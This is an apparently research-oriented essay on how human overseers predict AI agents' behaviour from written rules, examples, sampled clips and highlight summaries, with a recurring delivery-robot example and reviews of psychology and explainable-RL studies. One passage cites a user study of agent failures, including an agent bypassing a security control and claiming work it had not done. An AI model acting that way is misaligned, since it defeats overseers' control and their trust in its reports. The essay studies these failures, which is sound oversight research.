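Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010), in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, followed this up with four experiments. Similarity affected errors and response times even though the rules were simple and perfect and only irrelevant features varied in similarity. They conclude that the effects are "mandatory, non-strategic and not subject to conscious control". Their evidence is that feedback did not remove them. When people learned after each answer whether they had been right, they made only about four errors in 96, but were still 114 milliseconds faster on good figures that resembled an illustration. The conclusion is hard to reconcile with Allen's finding that people can suppress the influence when it misleads them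 on nearly every item.

### Competing explanations

People had not forgotten the rule in these experiments, since Thibaut and Gelaes left it in view and their students sorted the helpful look-alikes almost perfectly. Nor had they all abandoned it, because then they would have got every misleading look-alike wrong. They might, however, use the rule on some items and memory on others. Average error rates can't settle this. *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments* describes a model of numerical estimates with the same ambiguity:

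judgment = α × (answer from similarity) + (1 − α) × (answer from the rule).

The weight α can mean that a person blends the two answers every time, or that they rely on similarity alone with probability α.

Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, tested the idea that people switch between the rule and memory. Their computer model chose one or the other for each figure, depending on how well each had worked before. Without feedback, a version that used memory on a tenth of the figures came fairly close to people's overall errors and speed. With feedback, the model learned to avoid memory, which was right only half the time in this task. A version that made as many errors as people did then predicted responses 34 milliseconds faster for familiar-looking figures, less than a third of the advantage people showed. People seem to be influenced by old cases even when they apply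 the rule.

One remaining explanation is that a new item reminds people of an old one while they are still checking features, and they sometimes recall the old answer before they finish applying the rule. Gordon Logan proposed a race of this kind in 1988 to explain how skills become automatic. It explains why people make many errors on close look-alikes, and why they notice their mistakes at once, when they finish applying the rule. People also took longer over the misleading look-alikes that they got right, which suggests that conflicting answers compete before the person responds.

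The other possibility is that similarity changes how people perceive the features. A familiar-looking figure may be easier to perceive, so people find the triangle or the cross sooner. This fits the results for the geometric figures better than a race does, because people were on average slightly faster to reject a rule-breaker that resembled an illustration than one that didn't (about 830 milliseconds against 880). A remembered "good" answer should have slowed them down. But easier perception alone doesn't explain why students put nearly half of the misleading animals in the wrong category. Both processes may well exist, with retrieval mattering more when people have practised answers to distinctive cases.

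### The delivery robot with a photograph

Suppose a summary of the delivery robot lists its three rules and uses a photograph to illustrate the first, which is that the robot stops if a person is within two metres. The overseer must then predict what the robot does in a scene similar to the photograph.

| | Photograph in the summary | New case |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Corridor with a green floor | The same corridor |
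| Person | Cleaner in a yellow vest | The same cleaner |
| Battery | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Distance to the person | 1.5 metres | 2.5 metres |
| What the robot does | Stops | Drives on |

Under the rules, the robot takes the shortest route, because nobody is within two metres and the battery is well charged. But the scene matches a photograph of the robot standing still in every detail except the one that determines whether it moves. An overseer who relies on the photograph will expect the robot to stop, and may not warn the cleaner. The photograph would probably have influenced this prediction less if it had shown a different person in the lobby. A written description of the same scene might also be safer than a photograph, given what Allen found with lists of features.

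Such errors are easy to miss in an average. An overseer might make 20 predictions, four of them about cases that misleadingly resemble the illustration. At the most extreme error rates from the animal experiments, 45 percent on those four and 3 percent on the rest, the overseer would be right about 89 percent of the time overall but only 55 percent of the time on the look-alikes.

All this is inferred from categorisation experiments, in which people sorted drawings and did not predict an AI agent. The largest effect came from animals that people had sorted repeatedly with feedback. For an overseer who has a clear rule and looks at a photograph once, the effect is probably closer to the small ones found with geometric figures. A direct test would give two groups the same correct rules for an agent, show illustrations to only one group, and compare their predictions and confidence on cases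 that resemble an illustration but differ in the feature that decides the action. A third group could see the cleaner at both distances, with the robot stopped in one photograph and moving in the other, so that they would not associate the scene with a single answer.

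## Teaching a hidden rule by words or by demonstration

A reader can learn only what the person who wrote the policy summary or chose its examples conveys. In the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied both the rules and the cases. In *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023), one participant instead taught a hidden rule to another, either in words or by demonstration, and the researchers then tested what the second had learned.

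The pairs played an online game. Each round showed 20 coloured shapes in four clusters, and each shape collected added or subtracted a point. The learner saw only the shapes, while the teacher also saw what each was worth. The learner had eight seconds to collect shapes by steering a figure around the screen. The teacher then either typed messages, which the learner could not answer, or played the same round while the learner watched. After ten rounds, learners gave the value of each of the eight possible coloured shapes or said they did not know. Someone who guessed every value would get four right on average.

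Watching a teacher play is much like reading an example-based summary. A chat message can state the rule directly, though teachers were free to write anything.

### Simple and complex rules

The objects varied in colour (blue or pink), shape (square or triangle) and fill (solid or hollow). Four of the eight combinations earned a point, and the researchers varied how hard it was to say which four. They ranked the concepts by Boolean complexity, which Jacob Feldman used in 2000 to predict how difficult a concept is to learn. *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* gives his definition as the number of features, counting repeats, in the shortest logical formula equivalent to the concept. "Blue" has a complexity of 1, and "solid and pink, or hollow and blue" has a complexity of 4.

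The table shows one version of each concept. The last column shows how many of the eight objects a person would get right with the best single-feature rule.

| Objects that earn a point | Boolean complexity | Right answers from the best one-feature rule |
|---|---|---|
| Blue shapes | 1 | 8 of 8 |
| Solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes | 4 | 4 of 8 |
| All triangles except the hollow pink one, and the hollow blue square | 6 | 6 of 8 |

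The value of 6 comes from Feldman's taxonomy, but it is not the true minimum. Four features are enough to describe the objects in the bottom row, as the solid triangles plus the hollow blue shapes. The two harder concepts are therefore equally complex by the definition, although people in earlier experiments had more trouble learning the one in the bottom row. It is safer to use the three numbers to rank the concepts by difficulty than to measure how much harder one is than another.

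### What words conveyed and demonstrations lost

Among the 208 pairs who finished the first experiment, learners knew more of the eight values if their teacher had used words, and this advantage grew with complexity. Its size follows from the statistical model that Sumers and colleagues fitted. For a concept of complexity c, the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of a right answer with words and with demonstrations is

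2 × [0.38 + 0.11 × (c − 3.67)],

where 3.67 is the average complexity of the three concepts. The odds were therefore about 1.2 times as high with words for the simplest concept, 2.3 times as high for the middle one and 3.6 times as high for the hardest. If a learner would get half of the objects right from demonstrations of the hardest concept, words would raise that to about 78 percent.

Demonstration learners also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. Someone who watches a teacher collect mostly triangles, for example, may conclude that triangles are good and squares are bad. The rule implied by each learner's eight answers was less complex on average after demonstrations than after verbal teaching, though the difference was only just reliable. A rule based on one feature is a reasonable shortcut for the hardest concept, because it gets six of the eight objects right. But demonstration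 learners also simplified the middle concept, for which no single feature does better than guessing. Learners often oversimplified the hardest concept even when their teacher used words, and some teachers may have deliberately taught a rule that was good enough to earn points.

An overseer could make the same mistake. Suppose the delivery robot takes the service lift with heavy parcels in the morning and with light parcels in the afternoon. Someone who sees three clips of it entering the lift with a heavy parcel may conclude that heavy parcels go by lift, which is wrong for every afternoon delivery. The game doesn't show how sure such a person would be, because the accuracy score counts a learner's "don't know" as a wrong answer.

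### Teachers who could not see the features

Sumers and colleagues suspected that words did better because a teacher can name a feature, whereas a demonstration only involves particular objects. To test this, they ran a second experiment with 284 pairs, using only the concepts of complexity 1 and 4. They hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see where each object was and whether it was good or bad. Learners saw the features as before.

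Hiding the features severely impaired teaching in words but hardly affected teaching by demonstration. Teachers who saw the features wrote about them. Teachers who didn't see them wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which describe one layout and don't apply to the next. These teachers typed more but conveyed less. One of them listed the value of every object in every round, which gives the learner enough information to work out the rule, but most teachers found such methods too laborious. Even with the simplest concept, which most learners eventually understood, pairs who relied on words without seeing the features earned fewer points over the ten rounds than pairs who used demonstrations.

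Demonstrations still worked when teachers could not see the objects' features, because teachers mostly played well. In 75 percent of demonstrations, the teacher earned the highest possible score for the round, which requires knowing what the objects are worth but not what they look like. This result is less impressive for the concept of complexity 4, because demonstration learners did poorly on it whether or not their teacher saw the features.

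With the more complex concept, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy, but their learners found it difficult. Teachers and learners who used chat rated the difficulty similarly. This suggests that someone who writes a summary using examples could easily fail to notice that readers are confused.

An earlier game produced the same pattern. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) gave objects values from −10 to 10 that depended on colour and shape, and again hid these features from some teachers. They tested 164 pairs, and had another 111 people play alone to measure how well a learner does with no teaching or with perfect knowledge.

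| Player | Mean final score |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the values on screen | 168 |
| Learner with demonstrations, teacher could not see the features | 105 |
| Learner with chat, teacher saw the features | 100 |
| Learner with demonstrations, teacher saw the features | 98 |
| Learner with chat, teacher could not see the features | 59 |
| Alone, with only colours and shapes on screen | 59 |

On average, players taught through chat by a teacher who could not see the features did no better than players with no teacher. The other three kinds of teaching closed roughly 40 percent of the gap between an untaught player and one with perfect knowledge.

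Learners with similar scores had learned different things. Circles had positive values in this game, and for half of the pairs pink circles were worth the most. Sumers and colleagues used choices from the last three rounds to estimate how much learners valued each feature. Demonstration learners put more weight on circles in general. Only chat learners whose teacher saw the features gave pink circles the right extra weight. But many of their teachers named the most valuable objects straight away and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless, so a precise written rule could still leave out something the learner needed.

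### Concepts that the writer and the reader share

A rule summary therefore works only if its writer has the concepts that govern the agent's behaviour and its reader can recognise them in a new situation. Suppose the delivery robot slows wherever a polished floor reflects the ceiling lights, but the engineer sees only a map of where it slowed. The engineer can list the places, much as the teachers without features listed positions, but the list will be useless in another building. A video would show the reflections without anyone having to name them, but the overseer would still have to pick them out from everything else in the picture. A video wouldn't help if the robot reacted to something invisible, such as heat.

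Both games tested only the teacher's side of this condition, since learners always saw the features. *When instructions don't help* (Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby, 2021) provides evidence about the reader's side. In the study, 58 students sorted striped discs into two categories over 600 trials, with feedback after each. In one version, a disc belonged to category A if its stripes were thick and tilted. Students who knew this from the start got 82 percent right in the last 50 trials, while those who had to work it out got 65 percent. In the other version, a disc belonged to A if its stripes were "more thick than tilted". A machine that measured width and angle could apply this rule perfectly, but people have no common scale for the two. Students got 80 percent right whether or not they knew the rule.

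With only 13 to 16 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Still, people apparently gained nothing from the second rule beyond what practice gave them, even though it was true and used familiar words. Similarly, telling an overseer that a robot drives on if its delivery is more urgent than the corridor is crowded may describe the policy exactly but be little help in predicting what the robot will do, especially if the overseer gets no feedback to practise with. Rules about features with common names are a safer choice. *Nameability supports rule-based category learning in children and adults* (Zettersten, Bredemann and colleagues, 2023) found that people learn rules more easily when the features are easy to name.

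### Words, examples or both

A summary can also combine a rule with examples. Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019), in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, compared the combination with each format alone. Their teachers first learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, for instance by how wide the mouth was open. Those who reached 85 percent accuracy prepared three lessons: a written explanation, a set of labelled fish that they designed themselves, and a lesson with both. Each student received one of these and then sorted 30 fish, where guessing would get half right. (The title comes from the length of the lessons. Teachers wrote about 35 words on average when they had only words, and drew about five fish when they had only pictures.)

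Moskvichev (2022), in *Language-Based Learning*, analyses this experiment in more detail and adds two others. In the first, with 171 students, median accuracy was 97 percent with either the combined lesson or examples alone, and 90 percent with words alone. The advantage of the combined lesson was uncertain after he allowed for how well each teacher knew the rule. It was clearer in the second experiment, which had 316 students and used rules about a single feature. The odds of a right answer were about 1.6 times as high with the combined lesson as with words alone, and 1.7 times as high as with examples alone.

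Combined lessons also contained more material. In the first experiment, teachers typically used four fish and about 25 words in a combined lesson, four fish in an examples-only lesson, and about 32 words in a words-only lesson. Moskvichev doubts that quantity explains the result, because longer lessons were not associated with higher accuracy within the same condition. This is weak evidence at best, since teachers may write more when they are struggling to explain something. A better test would keep the total amount of material the same across conditions.

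The third experiment limited each lesson to ten words or two fish, but dropped the combined lesson. Some of the 291 students understood the rule and did well, while others scored near 50 percent, as if they had learned nothing. When the fish varied in more features irrelevant to the rule, examples seemed more likely to fail completely, while words showed no clear change. Santa Fe Institute's *Sharing visual categories through language*, a summary of the published research, concludes that words are more reliable when material is scarce. This is not firmly established, because the estimates for the two formats overlap considerably. However, the limit restricted words more than examples, since ten words was unusually short and two fish was already a common choice in the easiest condition.

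Moskvichev and colleagues also concluded in 2019 that examples work better than words when the two types look very similar. They based this on how much material teachers produced, and the later experiments did not support it.

Examples did about as well as words in the two experiments without a limit but fell behind in the coloured-shapes game. The fish rules were simpler, which probably explains some of the difference. The fish examples were also better suited to teaching. Teachers designed and labelled fish of both types, whereas a demonstration in the shapes game showed only what someone collected in eight seconds. An untouched object might have been bad or just too far away. People seem to adapt examples to a learner. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* reports that teachers who designed necklaces to convey reusable patterns made them simpler than chance would produce.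 An overseer may likewise learn more from contrasting examples that someone has chosen and labelled than from a recording of the agent at work.

Words and pictures can also refer to each other. In *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning*, Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky discuss a technique for teaching people to classify rocks in which the teacher both describes and illustrates a diagnostic feature. For the delivery robot, a teacher could state the rule and show a photograph with the two-metre distance marked on the floor. The marking might also make readers less likely to follow the photograph instead of the rule, as people did with the look-alike animals. In 2020, Sumers and colleagues suggested starting with demonstrations to show general behaviour and then adding specific corrections in words, but they did not test this order.

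### Teachers who knew the rule

The teachers in these experiments had reliable knowledge of the rule, which the writer of a policy summary often lacks. In the coloured-shapes game, teachers who saw the features also saw what every object was worth, so they could read the rule off the screen. In the first fish experiment, the researchers excluded the 40 of 169 recruited teachers who never reached 85 percent accuracy. The writer of a policy summary, whether an engineer or a language model, has to infer a trained agent's rule from a sample of its behaviour and may get it wrong.

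Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, simulated teachers of varying competence. The teachers and students were small neural networks that learned to communicate the values of colours and shapes, either in invented symbols or by demonstrated choices. Symbols worked better than demonstrations except in the simplest setting, which had three colours and three shapes. When a teacher had trained on only 5 percent of the possible ways to assign values, students who saw demonstrations did no better than chance, while students who received symbols still did well above it. This teacher used only two different messages, so each must have conveyed a rough generalisation.

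The simulated teacher was ignorant in an unusual way, so this result may not mean that ignorant teachers in general should use words. It received the correct values in every new game and lacked only practice at using and communicating them. Its demonstrations also came from its own play, so they could contain bad choices. A recording of a real agent doesn't have this problem, because the overseer needs to predict whatever the agent does, including its bad choices. If an engineer has written that the delivery robot stops only for people, a clip of it stopping for a dog would reveal the mistake.

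## Rare outcomes: being told the odds or seeing a sample

A clip can expose a mistake in a written rule only if it shows the agent doing something that contradicts the rule. A few examples will often miss rare behaviour, whereas a written summary can give its odds in a sentence. Psychologists have used gambles to study this contrast since the early 2000s. People who read the odds often choose differently from people who sample the outcomes, a difference known as the description-experience gap.

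### The same gambles, read and sampled

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons, one for each option. Each click showed a payoff drawn at random from that option, and students could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money, at two cents a point.

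In one problem, students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points. The gamble is slightly worse because it loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled outcomes. The table shows all four problems that included a sure option.

| Gamble | Sure option | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after reading | Took the gamble after sampling |
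|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Large loss | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | No win | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Large win | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | No loss | 72% | 44% |

In every row, students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Each percentage comes from only 25 students, but the average difference across the six problems was 36 percentage points, and only one of the six differences could easily be due to chance.

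### Outcomes that people miss or discount

The students stopped after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven per option. An outcome with a 10 percent chance fails to appear in seven draws almost half the time. In the problem with the rare large win, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw that win.

Even when a small sample contains a rare outcome, it tends to contain it less often than its odds imply. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option that gives a rare outcome 10 percent of the time. The expected number of rare outcomes is two, which 285 people will see, while 323 will see more and 392 will see one or none. In the experiment, 78 percent of samples contained the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. This affected what students chose. All 12 who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared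 with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

People may also give less weight to a rare outcome that they did see. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so it has less influence if people rely mainly on those.

### How much sampling error explains

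*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reanalysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the definition, and about 20 points when one option was safe. When people could sample freely, they drew a median of 20 times, and in 36 percent of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues conclude that this kind of sampling error is the largest cause of the gap.

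Sampling error isn't the only cause of the gap. The gap was still there across 3,681 cases in which people happened to see payoffs at close to their true rates. Studies designed to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times, also found an average gap of 14.8 points, with results from 3.5 to 26.1.

These figures don't reliably show how much sampling error explains, because the methods change more than the sample. For example, requiring people to draw 100 times also removes their choice of when to stop. Other researchers gave people a written description of someone else's sample, which made some of the choices trivial, such as choosing between getting nothing for certain and getting 3 points for certain.

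Researchers still disagree about how people weight the outcomes they see. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explains why people choose differently from samples than from stated odds. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) tested that view. Wulff and colleagues reviewed 32 analyses that compared people's choices with the frequencies they had experienced. People gave rare outcomes too little weight in 12 of the analyses and too much in 14. The other six found weights near the true frequencies, overweighting that was weaker than with stated odds, or nothing conclusive. The results seem to depend partly on whether one option is safe.

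Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, propose that the type of information matters more than how people receive it. On this account, people respond to the doubt that a sample, unlike a stated probability, leaves about the true odds. An overseer who reads "no failures in 20 tests" should therefore respond partly as if they had seen the tests, even though they only read a description.

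The extra influence of recent draws may matter less for an overseer. Wulff and colleagues found it only when people chose when to stop drawing, and the reader of a policy summary usually gets a fixed set of examples. Outcomes missing from that set are still a problem, however the reader weighs the examples it includes.

### Twenty clean examples

Suppose the delivery robot blocks a fire door in 1 percent of situations, and its summary shows what it did in 20 situations picked at random. The chance that none shows the failure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. If 1,000 overseers each received a different random set, about 818 would see no failure, 165 would see one and 17 would see more than one. None would see the true rate, because the lowest rate above zero that 20 examples can show is 5 percent.

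The overseer has to reason in the other direction, from a clean sample to how bad the robot could be. If the failure rate is r, the chance of n clean examples in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 clean examples, this gives a limit of 13.9 percent. A robot that blocks the door in nearly one situation out of seven would still produce a clean set of 20 about one time in 20. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the overseer needs 299 clean examples, because n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

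| Examples, all clean | Chance of this if the failure rate is 1% | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 39% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 299 | 5% | 1% |
| 2,995 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

For large samples, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean examples. Nobody will read 299 examples one by one, let alone 2,995, so for rare failures the overseer needs someone else to count and report the result in words. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can still happen many times. Ruling out that rate with random tests would take about three billion clean runs.

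The calculation also assumes that the examples are random and independent, that the reader would recognise a failure, and that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Twenty clips from one trip down one corridor provide little more information than a single example. If an engineer has removed clips that show failures, the limit is meaningless. Choosing unusual situations can reveal a failure with far fewer examples, but the share of failures among them no longer estimates how often the agent fails.

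### Confidence after a small sample

An overseer who has seen 20 clean examples may feel certain that the robot will behave well next time, but the examples alone don't justify certainty. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple benchmark that treats every failure rate as equally likely before the first example, puts the chance that the next situation is also clean at 21 ÷ 22, or about 95 percent. An overseer with good independent reasons to trust the robot could go higher.

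The usual scores barely penalize this kind of false confidence. If the robot fails in 1 percent of random situations, someone who always predicts good behaviour with complete certainty is right 99 percent of the time and has an expected Brier score of 0.0100. Someone who knows the failure rate and always predicts good behaviour with 99 percent confidence has an expected score of 0.0099. A prediction test must therefore deliberately include the rare situations to distinguish an overseer who knows about the fire doors from one who doesn't.

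Lejarraga and Lejarraga (2020), in *Confidence and the description–experience distinction*, found that people who sampled more were less confident, even though a larger sample is better evidence. Small samples may make choices look easier than they are. In the data that Wulff and colleagues pooled, the average payoffs people saw for two options typically differed by about 40 percent, compared with 19 percent for the true averages of the described options. People also chose the option with the better average in their sample 89 percent of the time when the sample lacked a possible outcome, but 66 percent of the time when it included every outcome.

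But Lejarraga and Lejarraga also found that people who read descriptions were more confident in both their information and their choice than people who sampled. This is reasonable for gambles, because the stated odds are exact. A written failure rate for an agent is an estimate from tests, so a reader who treats it as exact will be too sure of it.

### A stated risk can count for too much

A written summary can tell the overseer about a 1 percent failure, but the overseer may then react too strongly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain how people choose between described gambles. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which is larger than the probability when the outcome is rare. For losses, the version they fitted in 1992 gives a probability p the weight

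w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

A stated 1 percent then has a weight of about 4 percent. Suppose a blocked fire door costs $50 and an inspection that prevents it costs $1 per delivery. The expected loss without inspection is 50 cents per delivery, so inspecting every delivery isn't worth the money. But an overseer who gives the risk a weight of 4 percent treats the loss as about $2 and inspects every delivery.

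The weight describes how people choose, which may differ from what they believe. The same overseer might correctly predict one blocked door in 100 deliveries and still order the inspections. People who are told the rate can therefore make calibrated predictions but poor decisions. The 4 percent figure is only a rough guide for an overseer, because it comes from gambles for money and people differ.

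Examples can exaggerate a risk too. The 165 overseers who happened to see one blocked door in 20 clips saw blocked doors at five times the true rate. They may also remember a dramatic failure. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learned from experience gave rare outcomes too little weight, but underweighted them less when they were also extreme.

### Studies of automation and AI

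Few studies have tested whether this gap carries over to automated systems, and they mostly measure trust or perceived severity, not predictions of rare failures. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2016) noted in the abstract for one such study that most earlier research had let people experience a system's reliability without describing it.

*The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (Chen, Mishler and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which people sorted emails into phishing and legitimate ones with the help of an automatic detector. Feedback on the detector's performance brought both their reported trust and their behaviour closer into line with its reliability, while a description of that reliability raised only their reported trust. This is a reason not to rely on a stated accuracy figure alone. However, the detector's errors were common,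 so the experiments are weak evidence about failures that people would probably never see.

Experience has a strong effect when it includes a failure. Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found that people who had seen a fault-diagnosis aid make mistakes during training were less complacent about it than people who had only been told it might fail. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) likewise found that one failure by an automated system changes people's trust more than one success. These results are consistent with the gambling experiments, where many people ignored the rare outcome because they had rarely seen it.

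The closest evidence on current AI agents comes from *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 73 experienced users each read about five kinds of failure, such as an agent that bypasses a security control or claims work it hasn't done. On a five-point scale, users rated a failure 0.6 points less severe if they had experienced it than if they only thought it plausible, and they were also more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description-experience gap, in which a described risk influences people more than an experienced one.

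The comparison is loose because the users rated how serious a failure was, not how likely it was, and they were not randomly assigned to experience one. Those who had experienced a failure may have had a mild one or learned how to fix it. People who had a bad one may have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of the study.

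## Video summaries of game-playing agents

Random clips of an agent often miss its rare behaviour and show much that is routine. Viewers may learn more from clips of the moments when the agent's choice matters most. Amir and Amir (2018) developed HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that finds these moments. They compare its summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts use to show a player's skills, but the summaries are meant to include failures as well as successes. Other researchers have since tried different ways to select clips, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) tests written summaries against a HIGHLIGHTS baseline. Most of these studies asked viewers to judge which agent was better or how much they trusted one, which is easier than predicting what an agent will do.

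### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

Many agents learn a Q-value for each action in each situation. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in situation s and follows its policy afterwards. HIGHLIGHTS scores the importance of a situation by the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

A large gap means that choosing the wrong action would matter a lot. For a self-driving car, missing a motorway exit can mean a long detour, while missing a turn in a city may make little difference if the next turn is just as good.

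The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays. With the settings that Amir and Amir used, it works as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 games, and the algorithm computes the importance of every situation it reaches.
2. Until the summary has five clips, the algorithm adds a clip of each situation it considers. After that, it adds a clip only if the situation is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then drops.
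3. Each clip covers 40 consecutive situations, ten of them after the important one, so that viewers can see the context.
4. After adding a clip, the algorithm ignores the next 50 situations to prevent overlap.

The most important situations in a game may all look alike. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps only the more important of the two.

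The table applies both versions to the delivery robot, using invented Q-values. The robot meets the four situations in the order listed, far enough apart that the clips don't overlap, and the summary has room for two clips.

| Situation | Stop | Drive on | Turn back to the charger | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, battery at 80 percent | 9 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Person one metre ahead, battery at 80 percent | 8 | −40 | 5 | 48 |
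| Person a metre and a half ahead, battery at 80 percent | 8 | −37 | 5 | 45 |
| Empty corridor, battery at 4 percent | −20 | −15 | 6 | 26 |

Both versions start with the first two situations. HIGHLIGHTS then replaces the routine corridor scene with the scene of the second person, because 45 is more than 3, and rejects the low-battery scene, because 26 is less than 45. The viewer sees the robot stop twice for a person. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the second person scene with the first and rejects it, because 45 is less than 48. It then compares the two empty corridor scenes and keeps the one with the low battery. The viewer sees the robot stop for a person once and drive to the charger once.

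The formula also affects which clips people see. Amir and Amir warn that when an agent has many actions, the worst one may be a poor reference point because no agent would consider it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. By that measure, the low battery scores 21 and either person scores only 3, because the robot could avoid a collision by stopping or turning back.

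### Choosing the better Pac-Man agent

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agents differed only in how long they had trained:

| Training games | Average score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,262 |
| 400 | 2,732 |
| 2,000 | 3,826 |

In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose which agent should play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they chose the better agent, which they would do half the time by guessing. Each person compared all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and the first clips from the agent's play.

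The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, if people chose correctly 60 percent of the time with random clips, they would choose correctly about 78 percent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was reliable only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 training games. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best and worst agents, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on.

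A second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with the basic version and with random clips. Both versions did better than random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV had a clear advantage over the basic version only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart. For that pair, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high. Viewers often explained this choice by a single event, such as a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. That event pointed to the right answer, but with only five clips per agent, a different event could have misled them.

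Viewers also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7, and confidence and accuracy often did not rise together. In the second experiment, people chose more accurately with basic HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. When they compared the best and worst agents, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them more confident than the basic version did, without a detectable gain in accuracy. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

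In a separate task, people compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful. In the first experiment, they tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS to the other clips, but the preference was reliable only for the best agent. Unlike the first clips, HIGHLIGHTS showed this agent luring ghosts and then eating them. People had no clear preference between the two versions of HIGHLIGHTS.

### Critical states and trust

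Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, used a similar idea to help people decide when to take control from a robot. They define a critical state as one where the best action is much better than an action picked at random:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over all actions > t,

where t is a threshold that the researchers choose. (A second definition uses states in which the policy strongly favours a few actions.) By this measure, the delivery robot's low battery scores almost as high as the person one metre ahead, at about 16 against 17.

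The viewer is supposed to compare the robot's critical states with their own idea of which states matter. The robot may take the wrong action in a critical state, treat a harmless state as critical, or fail to treat a dangerous one as critical. Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice each kind of error in Pong, a game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They showed 72 people either a set of critical states with at most one kind of error, or only the statement that the policy wins 95 percent of the time.

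Trust fell sharply when people saw the policy make a wrong move. It did not reliably fall when a critical state was missing or when a harmless one appeared among the critical states. There was weak evidence that people in these groups were slightly more inclined to take control. A missing state is hard to notice because the viewer has to think of a situation the summary doesn't show. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour still chose to take control in similar critical situations, even though they didn't need to.

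In a second study, 60 people judged two policies for driving on a motorway. The policies crashed about equally often, but the one with less training failed in some simple traffic situations. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, a second saw ten random states, and a third watched each policy drive for a minute. Only the people who had seen critical states were reliably more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one. They also gave the better policy higher trust ratings, but this difference could have been due to chance.

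People who saw the critical states were also less willing than people in the other groups to take control from either policy. An overseer could tell a good policy from a bad one and still trust the bad one too much. However, the main analysis combined seven dangerous situations, including two that the worse policy could not handle, so it doesn't show whether people took control at the right moments.

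### Adding saliency maps

A clip shows what an agent did but not what influenced its choice. A saliency map is meant to show those influences by colouring the parts of the picture that mattered most to the decision. The technique is popular, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 works that use it.

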